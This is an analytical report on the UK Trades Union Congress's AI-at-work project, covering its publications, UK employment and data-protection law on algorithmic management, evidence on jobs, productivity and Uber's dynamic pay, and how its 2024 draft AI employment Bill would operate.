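# The Trades Union Congress on AI at work: its publications, its draft Bill and their effect on UK policy

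## The TUC, its AI project and the law it wanted to change

The Trades Union Congress (TUC) is the federation to which most British trade unions belong. Since 2020 it has run a project on artificial intelligence at work, which began with a survey of workers and a legal study. In April 2024 the project produced a complete draft law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. The TUC's later papers cover job loss, skills and workers' say over new technology.

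The TUC dates from 1868 and has 47 member unions with more than 5.3 million members, according to its *What we do* page. In September 2023, it reported 48 unions and 5.5 million members. Member unions decide its policy, formally through Congress and its committees and informally in small working groups. Its staff carry out research, brief political parties, answer government consultations and train thousands of workplace representatives a year. The TUC also coordinates union seats on public bodies and steps in when two unions try to recruit the same workers.

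The TUC cannot make law, and it does not bargain with individual employers. Its member unions, such as GMB and Prospect, do the bargaining in workplaces where the employer recognises them. The TUC therefore has to persuade ministers and MPs to put new rights in statute, and unions to negotiate for clauses in workplace agreements, so its AI publications include both proposals for Parliament and guides for union representatives.

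### Algorithmic management

The project's first subject was algorithmic management, the use of automated or semi-automated systems to do or support a manager's work, such as hiring, allocating shifts, rating, disciplining or dismissing. In Italy, for example, the food delivery company Deliveroo used an app that sorted riders into three groups by their scores for reliability and flexibility, and gave the higher groups priority in access to work. The scores ignored riders' reasons, so a late cancellation because of illness or a sick child counted like any other. On 31 December 2020 a labour court in Bologna held that this was indirect discrimination. Allen and Masters (2021), in *Technology Managing People*, used the judgment to show that British-style discrimination law can apply to an algorithm. Robin Allen and Dee Masters are barristers who run the AI Law Consultancy at Cloisters chambers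 in London.

A solely automated decision is a decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement. UK data protection law applies special safeguards only to these decisions. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK government consultation paper on workplace monitoring, distinguishes them from decisions supported by software according to what the human does. Suppose that software flags an employee as a poor performer. If a manager looks into the circumstances and then decides, the software has supported a decision. If the manager approves whatever appears on the screen, the oversight is only a token, and the software is in effect making solely automated decisions.

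AI can also take over a worker's own tasks, such as drafting a clerk's letters. Such a system may change or remove the job, but it does not manage workers. The TUC's project largely left these effects on jobs aside until after the Bill. *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, by Adam Cantwell-Corn, the TUC's policy lead on technology, then opened with competing forecasts of mass redundancy and slow change, and with the risk that automation leaves people with fewer marketable skills.

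### The working group, the taskforce and the committee

The project's standing body is the TUC AI Working Group, which has representatives from 21 member unions. The policy officer Mary Towers led it, according to *The AI Bill project*, a TUC background paper to the Bill. In September 2023 the TUC added a taskforce to turn its demands into legislation. Allen, Masters and colleagues at the AI Law Consultancy drafted the Bill, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, provided the secretariat.

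A Special Advisory Committee commented on the drafts. Its co-chairs were Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, and Gina Neff, the Minderoo Centre's executive director. Five unions had seats (Prospect, Community, CWU, USDAW and GMB), as did techUK, which represents technology companies, and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers. Other members came from the British Computer Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Institute for the Future of Work, Connected By Data, UKBlackTech, the research programme RAI UK and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. At the launch the TUC also named four MPs from three parties (David Davis, Darren Jones, Mick Whitley and Chris Stephens). Whitley sponsored a private member's bill on AI and employment that drew on the TUC's manifesto.

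The committee met three times, in September and November 2023 and February 2024. Members received the latest draft before each meeting and could send written comments, and the lawyers revised the text after each meeting. The TUC's Executive Committee approved the result for publication on 5 March 2024.

The list of committee members might suggest more support for the Bill than it shows. The TUC says that the policy in the Bill is its own and that nobody should attribute it to the organisations on the committee unless they have said so. Because techUK and the CIPD were on the committee, people close to employers and suppliers had the chance to object to particular clauses, but this does not mean that either body wants them enacted.

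The main publications of the project and its successors run as follows:

- **30 November 2020:** the TUC's *Technology managing people*, a report on workers' experience of AI in management.
- **25 March 2021:** the legal report by Allen and Masters and, on the same day, a manifesto on the fair use of AI at work, which the TUC announced in PoliticsHome's *Artificial intelligence poses an inhuman risk to worker rights*.
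- **August 2022:** *People Powered Technology*, a guide to negotiating collective agreements on digital management systems, which follows an earlier guide for representatives in the index of the TUC's *Work and the AI Revolution*.
- **18 April 2024:** the draft Bill, which the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) describes as a joint production with Cloisters and the TUC.
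- **August 2025:** the innovation strategy by Cantwell-Corn.
- **July 2026:** a paper in which the TUC (2026) called the routine exclusion of workers from technology decisions a key barrier to adoption.
- **28 September 2026:** the TUC's *Make Work Pay*, its response to the government's consultation on workplace monitoring.
- **18 November 2026:** the TUC's *Worker-centred technology*, a report for its Welsh branch by Philippa Collins and Sandy Gould on a workshop with more than 20 union representatives and officials.

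### What existing law requires

Britain has no employment statute written for AI. An employer that uses AI to manage people has to comply with several general laws, which do not protect everyone equally. An employee works under a contract of employment. "Worker" is a wider category that includes all employees and people who do work personally under other contracts, who have fewer rights than employees.

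The Equality Act 2010 covers job applicants, employees and workers, and prohibits discrimination based on nine protected characteristics, including sex, race, age and disability. The important form for software is indirect discrimination. A claimant must identify a "provision, criterion or practice" that the employer applies to everyone, and show that it puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage. The employer has a defence if the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but this will usually fail if a less discriminatory method would have served the same aim.

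Allen and Masters argued that an algorithm, or the data used to train it, can be such a practice, although no British court had confirmed this as of 2021. The Deliveroo ranking fits the definition well because one scoring rule applied to all riders but was likely to push more women down the queue, since women more often have caring duties that arise at short notice. Disabled people also have a right to reasonable adjustments, which might mean an interview with a person instead of software that scores facial movements. The UK government confirms that an employer remains responsible for the outcomes of an automated system.

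Data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), governs the personal data these systems use. An employer needs a lawful basis for using the data, for instance that doing so is necessary for the employment contract or for the employer's legitimate interests. It must keep the data accurate, collect no more than it needs and tell people how it uses their data. Where monitoring is intrusive or high risk, the employer must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the steps to reduce them.

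The old Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow an employer to make most such decisions if it provides the safeguards listed in Article 22C. The employer must give the person information about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health data.

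Health and safety law requires employers to assess workplace risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It sometimes also requires them to consult workers or their representatives, and this duty can cover monitoring technology. Allen and Masters knew of no case in which anyone had used this legislation to challenge the effects of new technology on mental health.

None of this gives workers a general say over whether an employer introduces a system. The Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004 come nearest, because they can require an employer to consult on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how it organises work. But they cover only undertakings with at least 50 employees and normally have no effect until enough employees ask for an arrangement. Redundancy law imposes a firmer duty. Under section 188 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation)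 Act 1992, an employer that proposes to make 20 or more employees redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult union or elected representatives. An employer that installs a rating system without proposing any dismissals has no duty to consult under this section. Even when consultation is required, the employer must only inform and hear the representatives, who have no veto.

Collective bargaining, in which a union and an employer negotiate towards an agreement, goes further. An employer that recognises a union must disclose information that the union's representatives need to bargain properly. A union that is not recognised has no such right and can do little to make an employer negotiate over AI.

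### The gaps that Allen and Masters found

When the legal report came out, the TUC warned of "huge gaps" in British law, but the report is more measured. In four of their 15 conclusions, Allen and Masters judged the existing rules adequate in principle: discrimination law, the right to privacy under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, unfair dismissal law for those who qualify, and the protection of union activity. Much of what they found missing was the means to use such rights.

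One of their four case studies is about a long-serving employee who had been through a difficult period in her personal life. Her employer's absence-management system tracked attendance and automatically started each stage of the disciplinary process. Several unauthorised absences had put her on a final written warning. Her attendance then became excellent, and the warning was about to expire when she fell ill again and sent in a doctor's note. The system failed to process the note and recorded the absence as unauthorised. It triggered a dismissal hearing, where the manager relied on the record and dismissed her.

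Allen and Masters thought that she would probably win a claim for unfair dismissal, because the employer had acted on a factual error and she could prove it with the doctor's note. They added that an employee with less than two years' service, or a worker who was not an employee, could not bring that claim and would have to rely on the data protection rule that personal data must be accurate. Employment tribunals, which are relatively cheap and accessible, cannot enforce that rule, so the claimant would have to go elsewhere.

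A human manager took the decision, which also makes the case a good test of the legal categories. If the manager's role was meaningful, this was algorithmic management, and the special safeguards for solely automated decisions did not apply, even though the software had supplied the only relevant fact.

Lack of information was the most general problem the report identified. A woman who never sees a job advertisement because an algorithm shows it mostly to men has no reason to suspect anything. The UK GDPR required employers to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" only for decisions within Article 22, and a generic description of the system was enough. Claimants could sue and ask a tribunal to infer discrimination from the system's opacity. Earlier equal pay cases gave this argument some support, but Allen and Masters regarded it as a poor substitute for information, since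 few people will sue without knowing whether they have a case.

Responsibility was also hard to trace. One company may write the algorithm, another supply the training data and a third sell the product to the employer, and the claimant has to work out who introduced the bias. The paper also raised the concern that trade agreements would protect secrecy. The UK–Japan agreement of October 2020 bars either country from demanding access to source code as a condition of sale. This concern looks weaker than the others, because the same article lets regulators and courts require disclosure for investigations and legal proceedings. However, that exception doesn't help a worker who wants an explanation before going to court.

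The complaint about data protection law was that it was vague. Almost any monitoring could pass as "necessary" for the employment contract or for the employer's interests, and there was little case law and no binding guidance to limit this. The choice between those two grounds also affected which further rights a worker had. Allen and Masters overstated the gap when they wrote that workers had no automatic right to human review where an employer relied on the employment contract. Article 22(3), which they reproduce, already required employers to offer human intervention when a solely automated decision rested on a contract. They were right that the provision did not help people whose manager had some real part in the decision.

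The law also gave people no right to be out of reach outside working hours and did not oblige employers to bargain collectively over AI. The authors made 17 recommendations in response, and three years later they drafted the Bill, which took up many of them.

### What has changed since 2021

The 2025 Act has since changed some of these rules. Article 22C ties the safeguards to the solely automated decision itself, which removes some of the old uncertainty about when a person can ask for a human to step in. The UK government also points to new guidance on what "meaningful" involvement is from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. But the Act dropped the general bar on such decisions, one of the protections Allen and Masters had wanted to clarify and keep. The woman with the doctor's note would gain from the new law only if she could show that her manager's part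 in the dismissal was a formality.

The gap in dismissal law is narrowing more clearly, because the two-year qualifying period is due to fall to six months in January 2027 under the Employment Rights Act 2025. Workers who are not employees will still have no claim for unfair dismissal. The new data protection articles do not entitle anyone to a personal explanation of a decision in which a manager took a meaningful part. In July 2026 the government was still asking whether it should legislate for a duty to consult before employers introduce monitoring technology.

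## The TUC's case for regulation and the evidence behind it

In March 2021 the TUC turned the findings of the legal report into demands. The TUC's *Dignity at work and the AI revolution* is a short manifesto in two parts, with values that employers could adopt at once and proposals that mostly need new law or official guidance. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Employers already use AI for decisions that change people's lives, including whom they hire and whom they make redundant, and the pandemic has sped up its spread.
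2. The technology could improve working life, but if nobody acts it may entrench inequality, unfair treatment and unsafe practices.
3. Workers cannot challenge an unfair decision if they don't know that software made it, how it did so or whether the data were accurate.
4. Employers hold most of the data, so workers acting alone have little influence over how these systems treat them.
5. Parliament should therefore give workers new rights over high-risk decisions, and oblige employers to consult unions before they introduce such systems.

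The TUC's claim about secrecy is the best supported, because it follows from the gaps in the law that Allen and Masters described. Its claim about unfair treatment is partly a prediction. Its example of discrimination is facial recognition trained only on white faces, and the manifesto has no figures for how many workers such systems have harmed. The TUC also argues that people need human contact at work and should not feel that technology has absolute control over them, which would apply even to an accurate and unbiased system.

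The legal proposals include rights to human review of any high-risk decision, to a personalised explanation and to deal with somebody in person. Employers would keep a register of their systems that staff and job applicants could read. In discrimination claims over high-risk systems, the burden of proof would move to the employer, and everyone in the supply chain would be liable unless they had taken reasonable steps. Workers harmed by inaccurate data could bring a new tribunal claim, which would have helped the woman whose doctor's note the absence system failed to process. The TUC also wanted rights to disconnect from work and to "data reciprocity", under which workers could collect and combine data from their workplace for their unions to analyse. It asked for the broadest definition of "high-risk" that would not inhibit harmless uses, and left the details to guidance for each sector.

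### From fair decisions to shared gains

In the August 2025 strategy, Cantwell-Corn looks beyond the manifesto's concern with decisions on individual workers and asks who steers the technology and who profits from it. His main premise is that, historically, rapid technical change has brought broad social progress only when working people had some power over it.

He starts with public research funding. UK Research and Innovation, the main funder, received £25 billion over the three years to 2025, and he wants it to involve workers and unions when it funds technologies that will affect jobs. His model is the US, where the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set up a new directorate in the National Science Foundation and required it to take in the views of unions. In 2024 the foundation agreed a five-year partnership with the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. By the time he wrote, the second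 Trump administration was threatening these programmes.

The British public sector also spends about £14 billion a year on private technology suppliers. Cantwell-Corn wants public bodies to build their own systems by default, buy jointly when they have to buy, and require union access and decent conditions in every contract. In November 2026 the TUC took the same approach to the health service in *We're calling for an NHS-led alternative to Palantir*, which is about a US data software supplier.

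To share the gains, he proposes that collective bargaining should cover the introduction of new technology, that staff should elect a third of the board in companies with more than 250 employees, and that the government should tax capital gains at the same rates as income. On regulation, he wants Parliament to enact the Bill's provisions and to let unions use data rights on workers' behalf. For people who lose their jobs, he asks for better out-of-work benefits, more employer spending on training and an AI workforce plan for each industrial sector. He thinks new jobs may not be enough for workers such as London's 105,000 private hire drivers. The government expects self-driving vehicles to create about 40,000 jobs, but a displaced driver may not be able to do any of them.

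Several of these demands are older than the current wave of AI, as Cantwell-Corn acknowledges about company law and tax. AI may make them more urgent, but there is little here to answer objections to worker directors that are unrelated to AI.

Developers can also train a model on the work of illustrators, authors and musicians, then sell a product that competes with them. In a separate manifesto, *Artificial intelligence for creative workers*, the TUC asks that developers obtain consent before using such work, pay for it and disclose their training data. The TUC prefers collective agreements where possible, because the parties can update them more easily than Parliament can amend a statute.

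### What the polls measure

The TUC has published polling at each stage of the project. For its 2020 report, it surveyed workers and union representatives and used polling by the research company BritainThinks. The TUC reported that only 28% of workers were comfortable with technology making decisions about people at work.

YouGov questioned 1,451 working adults online on 4 and 5 April 2024, two weeks before the Bill's launch, as part of a weighted sample of 2,324 UK adults. According to the TUC, 69% thought that employers "should have to consult their staff first" when they plan to bring in AI or other new technology. The TUC also reported that 77% opposed AI "being used to make" decisions about hiring and 86% about firing, while 71% opposed its use in performance management and bonus decisions. However, someone who opposes AI making a decision to dismiss may still accept software that gives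 a manager information, and the Bill regulates both.

In July 2025 Survation polled an online panel of 2,605 UK adults. It found that 51% were concerned about the impact of AI and new technologies on their job, rising to 62% of workers aged 25 to 34. It also found that 50% thought workers and unions should have an equal say with business in shaping AI, while 17% opposed this and about a third took neither side. When the TUC announced the result, it described the 50% as a "majority of public".

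In an independent poll by King's College London, published in May 2026, 69% of workers worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, according to HRreview's *Public fears AI job losses as entry-level roles come under pressure*. But 55% were not worried that AI would replace their own job, according to Workplace Journal's *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds* (2026). This is compatible with the Survation result, because Survation asked about any impact on the job, and its respondents' main concerns included changes to terms and conditions.

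All these figures measure attitudes. They are good evidence that prior consultation is popular, though the TUC commissioned the 2024 and 2025 polls and used them to launch its own proposals. They can't show how often algorithmic management harms people. Some of the people it harms, like the woman who never sees the job advertisement, don't know about it.

### Does involving workers make technology work better?

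The TUC also argues, to employers as much as to ministers, that employers who leave workers out of decisions about AI will choose worse systems and notice faults later. It says workers know which tasks have awkward exceptions and where errors will show up, while boards and suppliers often don't. This practical argument is central to *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the TUC's July 2026 evidence to Parliament's Business and Trade Committee.

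Cantwell-Corn's main British example is the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for publicly funded cases. In 2016 it partly automated the assessment of barristers' claims, without consulting the case workers who had been assessing them. The new system wrongly assessed 19% of claims, compared with 3% for case workers, and the agency had to deal with overpayments, audits and corrections. A representative of the PCS union was central to finding the problem.

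The example is weaker evidence for consultation than it looks. It comes from Connected by Data's *What happens when workers are ignored during digital transformation?*, which gives the error rate as 19% "at one point", so that figure may be a peak. The agency had also been through large budget cuts, staff complained of too little training, and the wider system had major outages in 2019 and 2020. Any of these could have contributed to the failure. The case does show that staff can catch errors that managers have missed. Showing that consultation would have prevented the errors would require a comparison with a similar agency that consulted its staff before introducing a similar system.

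The TUC also quotes a 2025 Microsoft report, according to which putting workers' views at the centre of AI design raises productivity, satisfaction and skills. This evidence is useful because it comes from a company that sells AI to employers. But it concerns tool design, and a legal duty to consult might not have the same effect. Employers that consult voluntarily may also be better managed in other ways, which would make consultation look more effective than it is.

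Some of the evidence counts against the simple version of the claim. University of California researchers, whom the TUC cites, studied a US technology company where employees chose to use AI tools. The employees worked faster, took on other people's tasks and extended work into more hours of the day. Individual choice did not protect them from this, and the TUC concludes that employers also need to redesign jobs. Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. Cantwell-Corn points out that France and Germany have wider union coverage and higher productivity than Britain, but the United States has narrower coverage than Britain and is also more productive.

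The November 2026 report for TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh branch, adds ideas to this argument but does not test it. Collins and Gould asked participants in a one-day workshop to describe a technology at their workplace, with its benefits and challenges. The discussions produced a list of what worker-centred technology would need, including human oversight, the maintenance of skills and a share in governance. Shipton (2026), in *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*, reported TUC Cymru's view that employers often exclude workers from discussions about workplace technology. The workshop cannot show how often this happens, because it had only about 20 participants, whom TUC Cymru recruited through its own networks. Collins and Gould also suggest pilots in one Welsh sector, which would supply evidence that the case now lacks if they included a proper comparison group.

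### Junior jobs

The TUC's committee evidence on employment relies mainly on a 2025 study by Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London. He scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could do in half the usual time, and averaged these scores across each firm's staff. He then compared more and less exposed firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that the two groups had followed very similar trends until then and gradually diverged afterwards.

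Firms highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%. PoliticsHome describes the data as millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that the 4.5% applies to firms with the maximum exposure, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, so it does not measure the effect on a typical employer.

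Klein Teeselink does not think the study decisively shows that automation was the cause, since firms that don't know whether they will need people in a few years may have stopped hiring before automating anything. He found almost no difference between exposed and unexposed firms in low-wage industries. The TUC adds that average pay in exposed firms rose by more than £1,300, and takes this as a sign that AI can lift the wages of existing staff. That inference is doubtful, because average pay also rises when a firm employs fewer juniors. In the interview, Klein Teeselink spoke of falling salaries in exposed firms and occupations.

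Other studies also find weaker demand for occupations exposed to AI. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, cites an estimate that by mid-2025 UK job postings in such occupations were 5.5% below their earlier trend. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) warns that this estimate does not control for other national changes, such as those to National Insurance. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey found an average fall of 6.1% in postings for highly exposed occupations across 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs analysed more than 800 occupations and also found the strongest pressure on entry-level workers, but a relatively small effect on the labour market as a whole, according to City AM's *Goldman*. In a CIPD survey of over 2,000 employers,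 17% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year.

The TUC's concern about junior jobs therefore has reasonable support, and the same evidence is consistent with its view that a rapid collapse in employment is unlikely. But these studies mainly support the strategy's proposals on training and social security. They provide little evidence about algorithmic management, and a right to an explanation of a dismissal would not help when firms stop advertising trainee posts.

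### Uber's pay algorithm

The best evidence on algorithmic management itself concerns Uber. The company used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which an algorithm sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got round this with data protection law. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, which requested personal data from Uber on drivers' behalf. The 258 drivers who took part contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. This is close to the data reciprocity the TUC asked for in 2021, although it took individual requests and a good deal of work to reconstruct fares from the files.

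| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay on Uber's definition, without waiting time (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it, and do not deduct fuel, insurance or other costs. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Uber's mean share did not change, which supports its statement that its cut has been stable. But it took a larger share of expensive fares and sometimes made a loss on other trips. Its revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, was 38% higher than in 2020 to early 2022.

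The TUC told the committee that Uber's commission had risen from roughly 25% to 29%, but did not say that these were median figures. Binns and colleagues warn that the drivers they studied were volunteers who may have had more problems with Uber than other drivers. They also cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period.

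The TUC's *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026) treats the results as proof that the system transfers value from workers to platforms, and says that dynamic pay makes stable income impossible. The claim about stable income goes too far, because the researchers could predict pay well once they trained their models on data from after the change. Drivers may in time relearn which trips are worth taking. Partington (2026) covered the report for the Guardian in *Dynamic pay on platforms such as Uber should be banned, says TUC*.

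The report contains accounts from 11 workers. Mehmet, who has driven for Uber in London for almost nine years, has about six seconds to accept or reject a job, and believes he will get less work if he rejects too many. He once found out that a passenger had paid £25 for a trip that earned him £12.50. He also had a heart attack after a slow day when he had worried about his earnings target, but one case can't show whether the pay system contributed. Such accounts explain how the system works for drivers, but not how common each experience is.

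The TUC asks the government to end dynamic pay, reform employment status and give unions collective data rights. It argues that if every worker gets different pay for every job, a union has no common rate to negotiate. This argument does not depend on whether average pay fell.

Worker Info Exchange helped supply the interviews as well as the trip data, so the report and the Oxford study are not fully independent. Richardson (2026) reported in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that the organisation's international arm filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026. The action covers drivers in seven countries and claims that affected UK drivers lose an average of £5,300 a year.

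### Have the productivity gains failed to appear?

The TUC told the committee that the promised productivity gains "have yet to materialise", largely because employers leave workers out of decisions. One study it cites in support is a trial by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. According to the abstract, which appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The tools dated from February to June 2025.

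That result is now dated. METR began a second experiment in August 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because more and more developers refused to join a study that required them to do some tasks without AI. Five months later, the TUC cited the older result without mentioning the update.

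In May 2026 METR (2026) published a survey whose participants thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts the size of these estimates, and its own staff gave the lowest ones. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

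A small experiment later that month, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared a newer model with an older one on a single programming task. People using the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older one. This suggests how quickly a measurement from early 2025 goes out of date, though the experiment did not compare either model with working unaided.

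The TUC's statement was about productivity across the economy, and faster programming does not show whether that has risen. Employers can lose the time saved to checking and rework, or may not reorganise work to use it. The TUC also cites an Anthropic study in which programmers who used AI worked no faster and showed 17% less mastery of the skill. The newer METR results do not contradict the finding about mastery, because a tool that speeds up a task may still leave its user with less practice.

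## How the draft Bill of 2024 would work

Suppose a company runs a warehouse with 300 staff, most of them employees and some casual workers on other contracts. It plans to buy software that scores how fast each person picks items from the shelves. The software compares the scores with the records of earlier staff, predicts who will keep missing the target and recommends dismissing them. A manager reads each recommendation and takes the final decision.

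The special safeguards in current data protection law would not apply to these dismissals if the manager played a meaningful part. The TUC's Bill would cover them either way. Most of the employer's duties in the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (Allen and Masters, 2024) would apply only where there is high-risk decision-making, and the Bill's explanatory notes give examples.

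### The trigger

The trigger has three parts. First, there must be an AI system, which the Bill defines in the words of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Second, an employer or its agent must use the system to make or support a decision about employees, workers or jobseekers. Third, the decision must be capable of producing "legal effects" or "other similarly significant effects" for the person.

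Legal effects are effects on someone's rights under contract, the common law or listed statutes, including the Equality Act and the National Minimum Wage Act. A schedule also lists decisions that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise, including those on recruitment, pay, working hours, performance, discipline and termination. The warehouse's software falls under performance and termination.

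The phrase about legal and similarly significant effects comes from the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, but the drafters left out the condition that the decision be solely automated. The Bill can therefore apply to a system even when a human takes part in the decision. In one of the drafters' examples, a bank's software ranks staff, and a manager who can move people up or down the list then sets the bonuses. The bank would still have to comply, as would the employer whose absence system failed to process a doctor's note.

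According to the notes, the Bill would not cover a bottle factory that uses AI to decide how many bottles to make, if the result does not affect shifts, because the AI makes no decision about workers. But it would cover a supermarket that uses footfall and weather data to set shift times, even if the software uses no data about the staff.

*Is the UK's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation sustainable?*, by the law firm CMS, calls the definition of high-risk broad and expects a substantial administrative burden. The drafters say the Bill does not cover a process that is "simply automated, routine, low impact", such as filtering a spreadsheet, and that ministers can issue guidance on what else to leave out. This only partly answers the criticism, because the exclusion appears in the notes and not in the Bill itself, while the schedule includes assessments of a person's interests, attitude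 and movements. Until ministers issued guidance, a cautious employer would have to treat most software that assesses its staff as high-risk.

The Bill's definition of AI may also be too narrow. If the warehouse programmed its software to recommend dismissal for anyone who picked fewer than 80 items an hour, it could argue that the software is not AI because it applies a fixed rule and infers nothing. Adams-Prassl (2026), a law professor at Oxford, observed in *Regulating AI at Work* that some management technologies may similarly fall outside the EU AI Act's definition. Adams-Prassl instead defines algorithmic management by what employers do with information about workers, whatever the technology. To address the problem, the Bill would require ministers to consult on its definitions at least every two years and give them the power to amend those definitions.

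The Bill and the EU Act both regulate AI by risk, but the EU Act sorts systems by area of use, while the Bill's test is how a decision could affect a particular person. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) reports that the draft EU Act named "employment, management of workers, and access to self-employment" as high-risk. Bird & Bird's *Employment Legal Update featured in the Global Gambling Monthly Roundup* says the Bill's high-risk definitions closely mirror the EU Act's, but the drafters trace them to the UK GDPR.

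Both tests would probably cover the warehouse's software, but with different consequences. Adams-Prassl criticises the EU Act as product safety law that gives individuals no meaningful rights. The Bill puts duties on the employer that uses the software and gives the people affected by the software rights they can enforce.

### Before the software goes live

The warehouse could not use the software for dismissals until it had completed a Workplace AI Risk Assessment (WAIRA). The assessment would have to describe the system, the companies and steps involved in producing it, the logic behind its recommendations, the data it uses and how the employer will monitor its accuracy. It would also have to assess the risks to rights under health and safety, human rights, equality and data protection law, and set out measures to eliminate them. For example, picking scores may lead people to hurry and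 injure themselves, and the target may penalise pregnant or disabled staff.

The company would then share the WAIRA with its employees and workers, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove or change anything harmful. The Bill expressly includes concerns about losing human contact with the employer. The company would have to take these concerns into account at least one month before it first uses the software.

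The company must also consult representatives, under a duty modelled on redundancy law. If it recognises a union for the pickers, it must consult that union. Otherwise it can choose between existing employee representatives with suitable authority and newly elected ones. Consultation must begin at least one month before the company starts using the system, and the company must give the representatives most of the contents of the WAIRA in writing.

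The company must consult the representatives "with a view to reaching agreement", but it can go ahead if they object. Collins and Atkinson, in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, identified collective bargaining as the main legal means by which British workers can influence algorithmic management. They also discussed EU proposals for greater co-determination, which, unlike the Bill, would give worker representatives a share in the decision.

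The employer must repeat the assessment and both consultations at least every 12 months. Later WAIRAs must also cover inaccurate decisions, effects on groups with protected characteristics, harm in the workplace and how often a human reviewer changed a decision. The notes give the example of software that flags unsafe behaviour in a warehouse. After a year, a manager checks 10% of the alerts against CCTV, records how many were wrong and looks for differences between groups.

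The picking company could check low scores in the same way, to see whether a blocked aisle or broken scanner had caused them. The second consultation may well be more useful than the first, because staff could then discuss actual error rates instead of the supplier's promises.

Finally, within three months of first using the software, the company must list it in a register that staff and jobseekers can read. The entry gives the software's purpose, the kinds of decision it contributes to, the types of data it uses and the date of any WAIRA. It need not include the WAIRA, so the register may not show a jobseeker how often the software is wrong.

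### After a dismissal

Suppose the software recommends dismissing a picker who has worked at the company for four months, and the manager does so. She had been slow for two weeks because the company had moved her to an aisle with heavy goods.

She has three months from learning of the decision to ask for an explanation. The company must answer in writing within 28 days, free of charge, and explain how the decision affects her personally. She also has six months to ask for a human to reconsider it. The reviewer must have suitable training, be able to discuss the facts and have the power to change the decision. The company must tell her the result within 28 days. In a similar example in the notes, a warehouse penalises an employee for slow work and breaches this duty because the employee cannot explain the delay to a person.

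She should ask for the explanation first, because the company need not explain a decision it has already reconsidered. A worse problem is that the section on reconsideration lets the company refuse a review if it is not reasonably practicable "to provide an explanation". Those words also appear in the section on explanations and look like a copying error. Read literally, they mean that decisions made by software too opaque to explain would also be exempt from human review. Yet a manager would not need to know how the software works to find out that the picker had changed aisles.

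If the company had skipped the WAIRA, the direct consultation or any of these later steps, she could complain to an employment tribunal within six months. The company would have to prove that it had complied. The tribunal could award compensation, including for injury to feelings, and recommend changes, such as retraining staff or ceasing to use a system whose main parameters the company cannot explain.

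As an employee, she could also claim automatic unfair dismissal if the principal reason for her dismissal was "unfair reliance on high-risk decision-making". This claim requires no minimum service. She could not bring an ordinary claim, even under the six-month qualifying period due in January 2027. The company would have to show that its decision-making was fair, and the tribunal would examine how far it had complied with the duties above. The Bill does not ban using AI to dismiss people, although Bird & Bird's summary lists such a ban. An employer that had followed every step could still dismiss on the software's recommendation. Adams-Prassl, by contrast, wants to prohibit automated termination in all circumstances.

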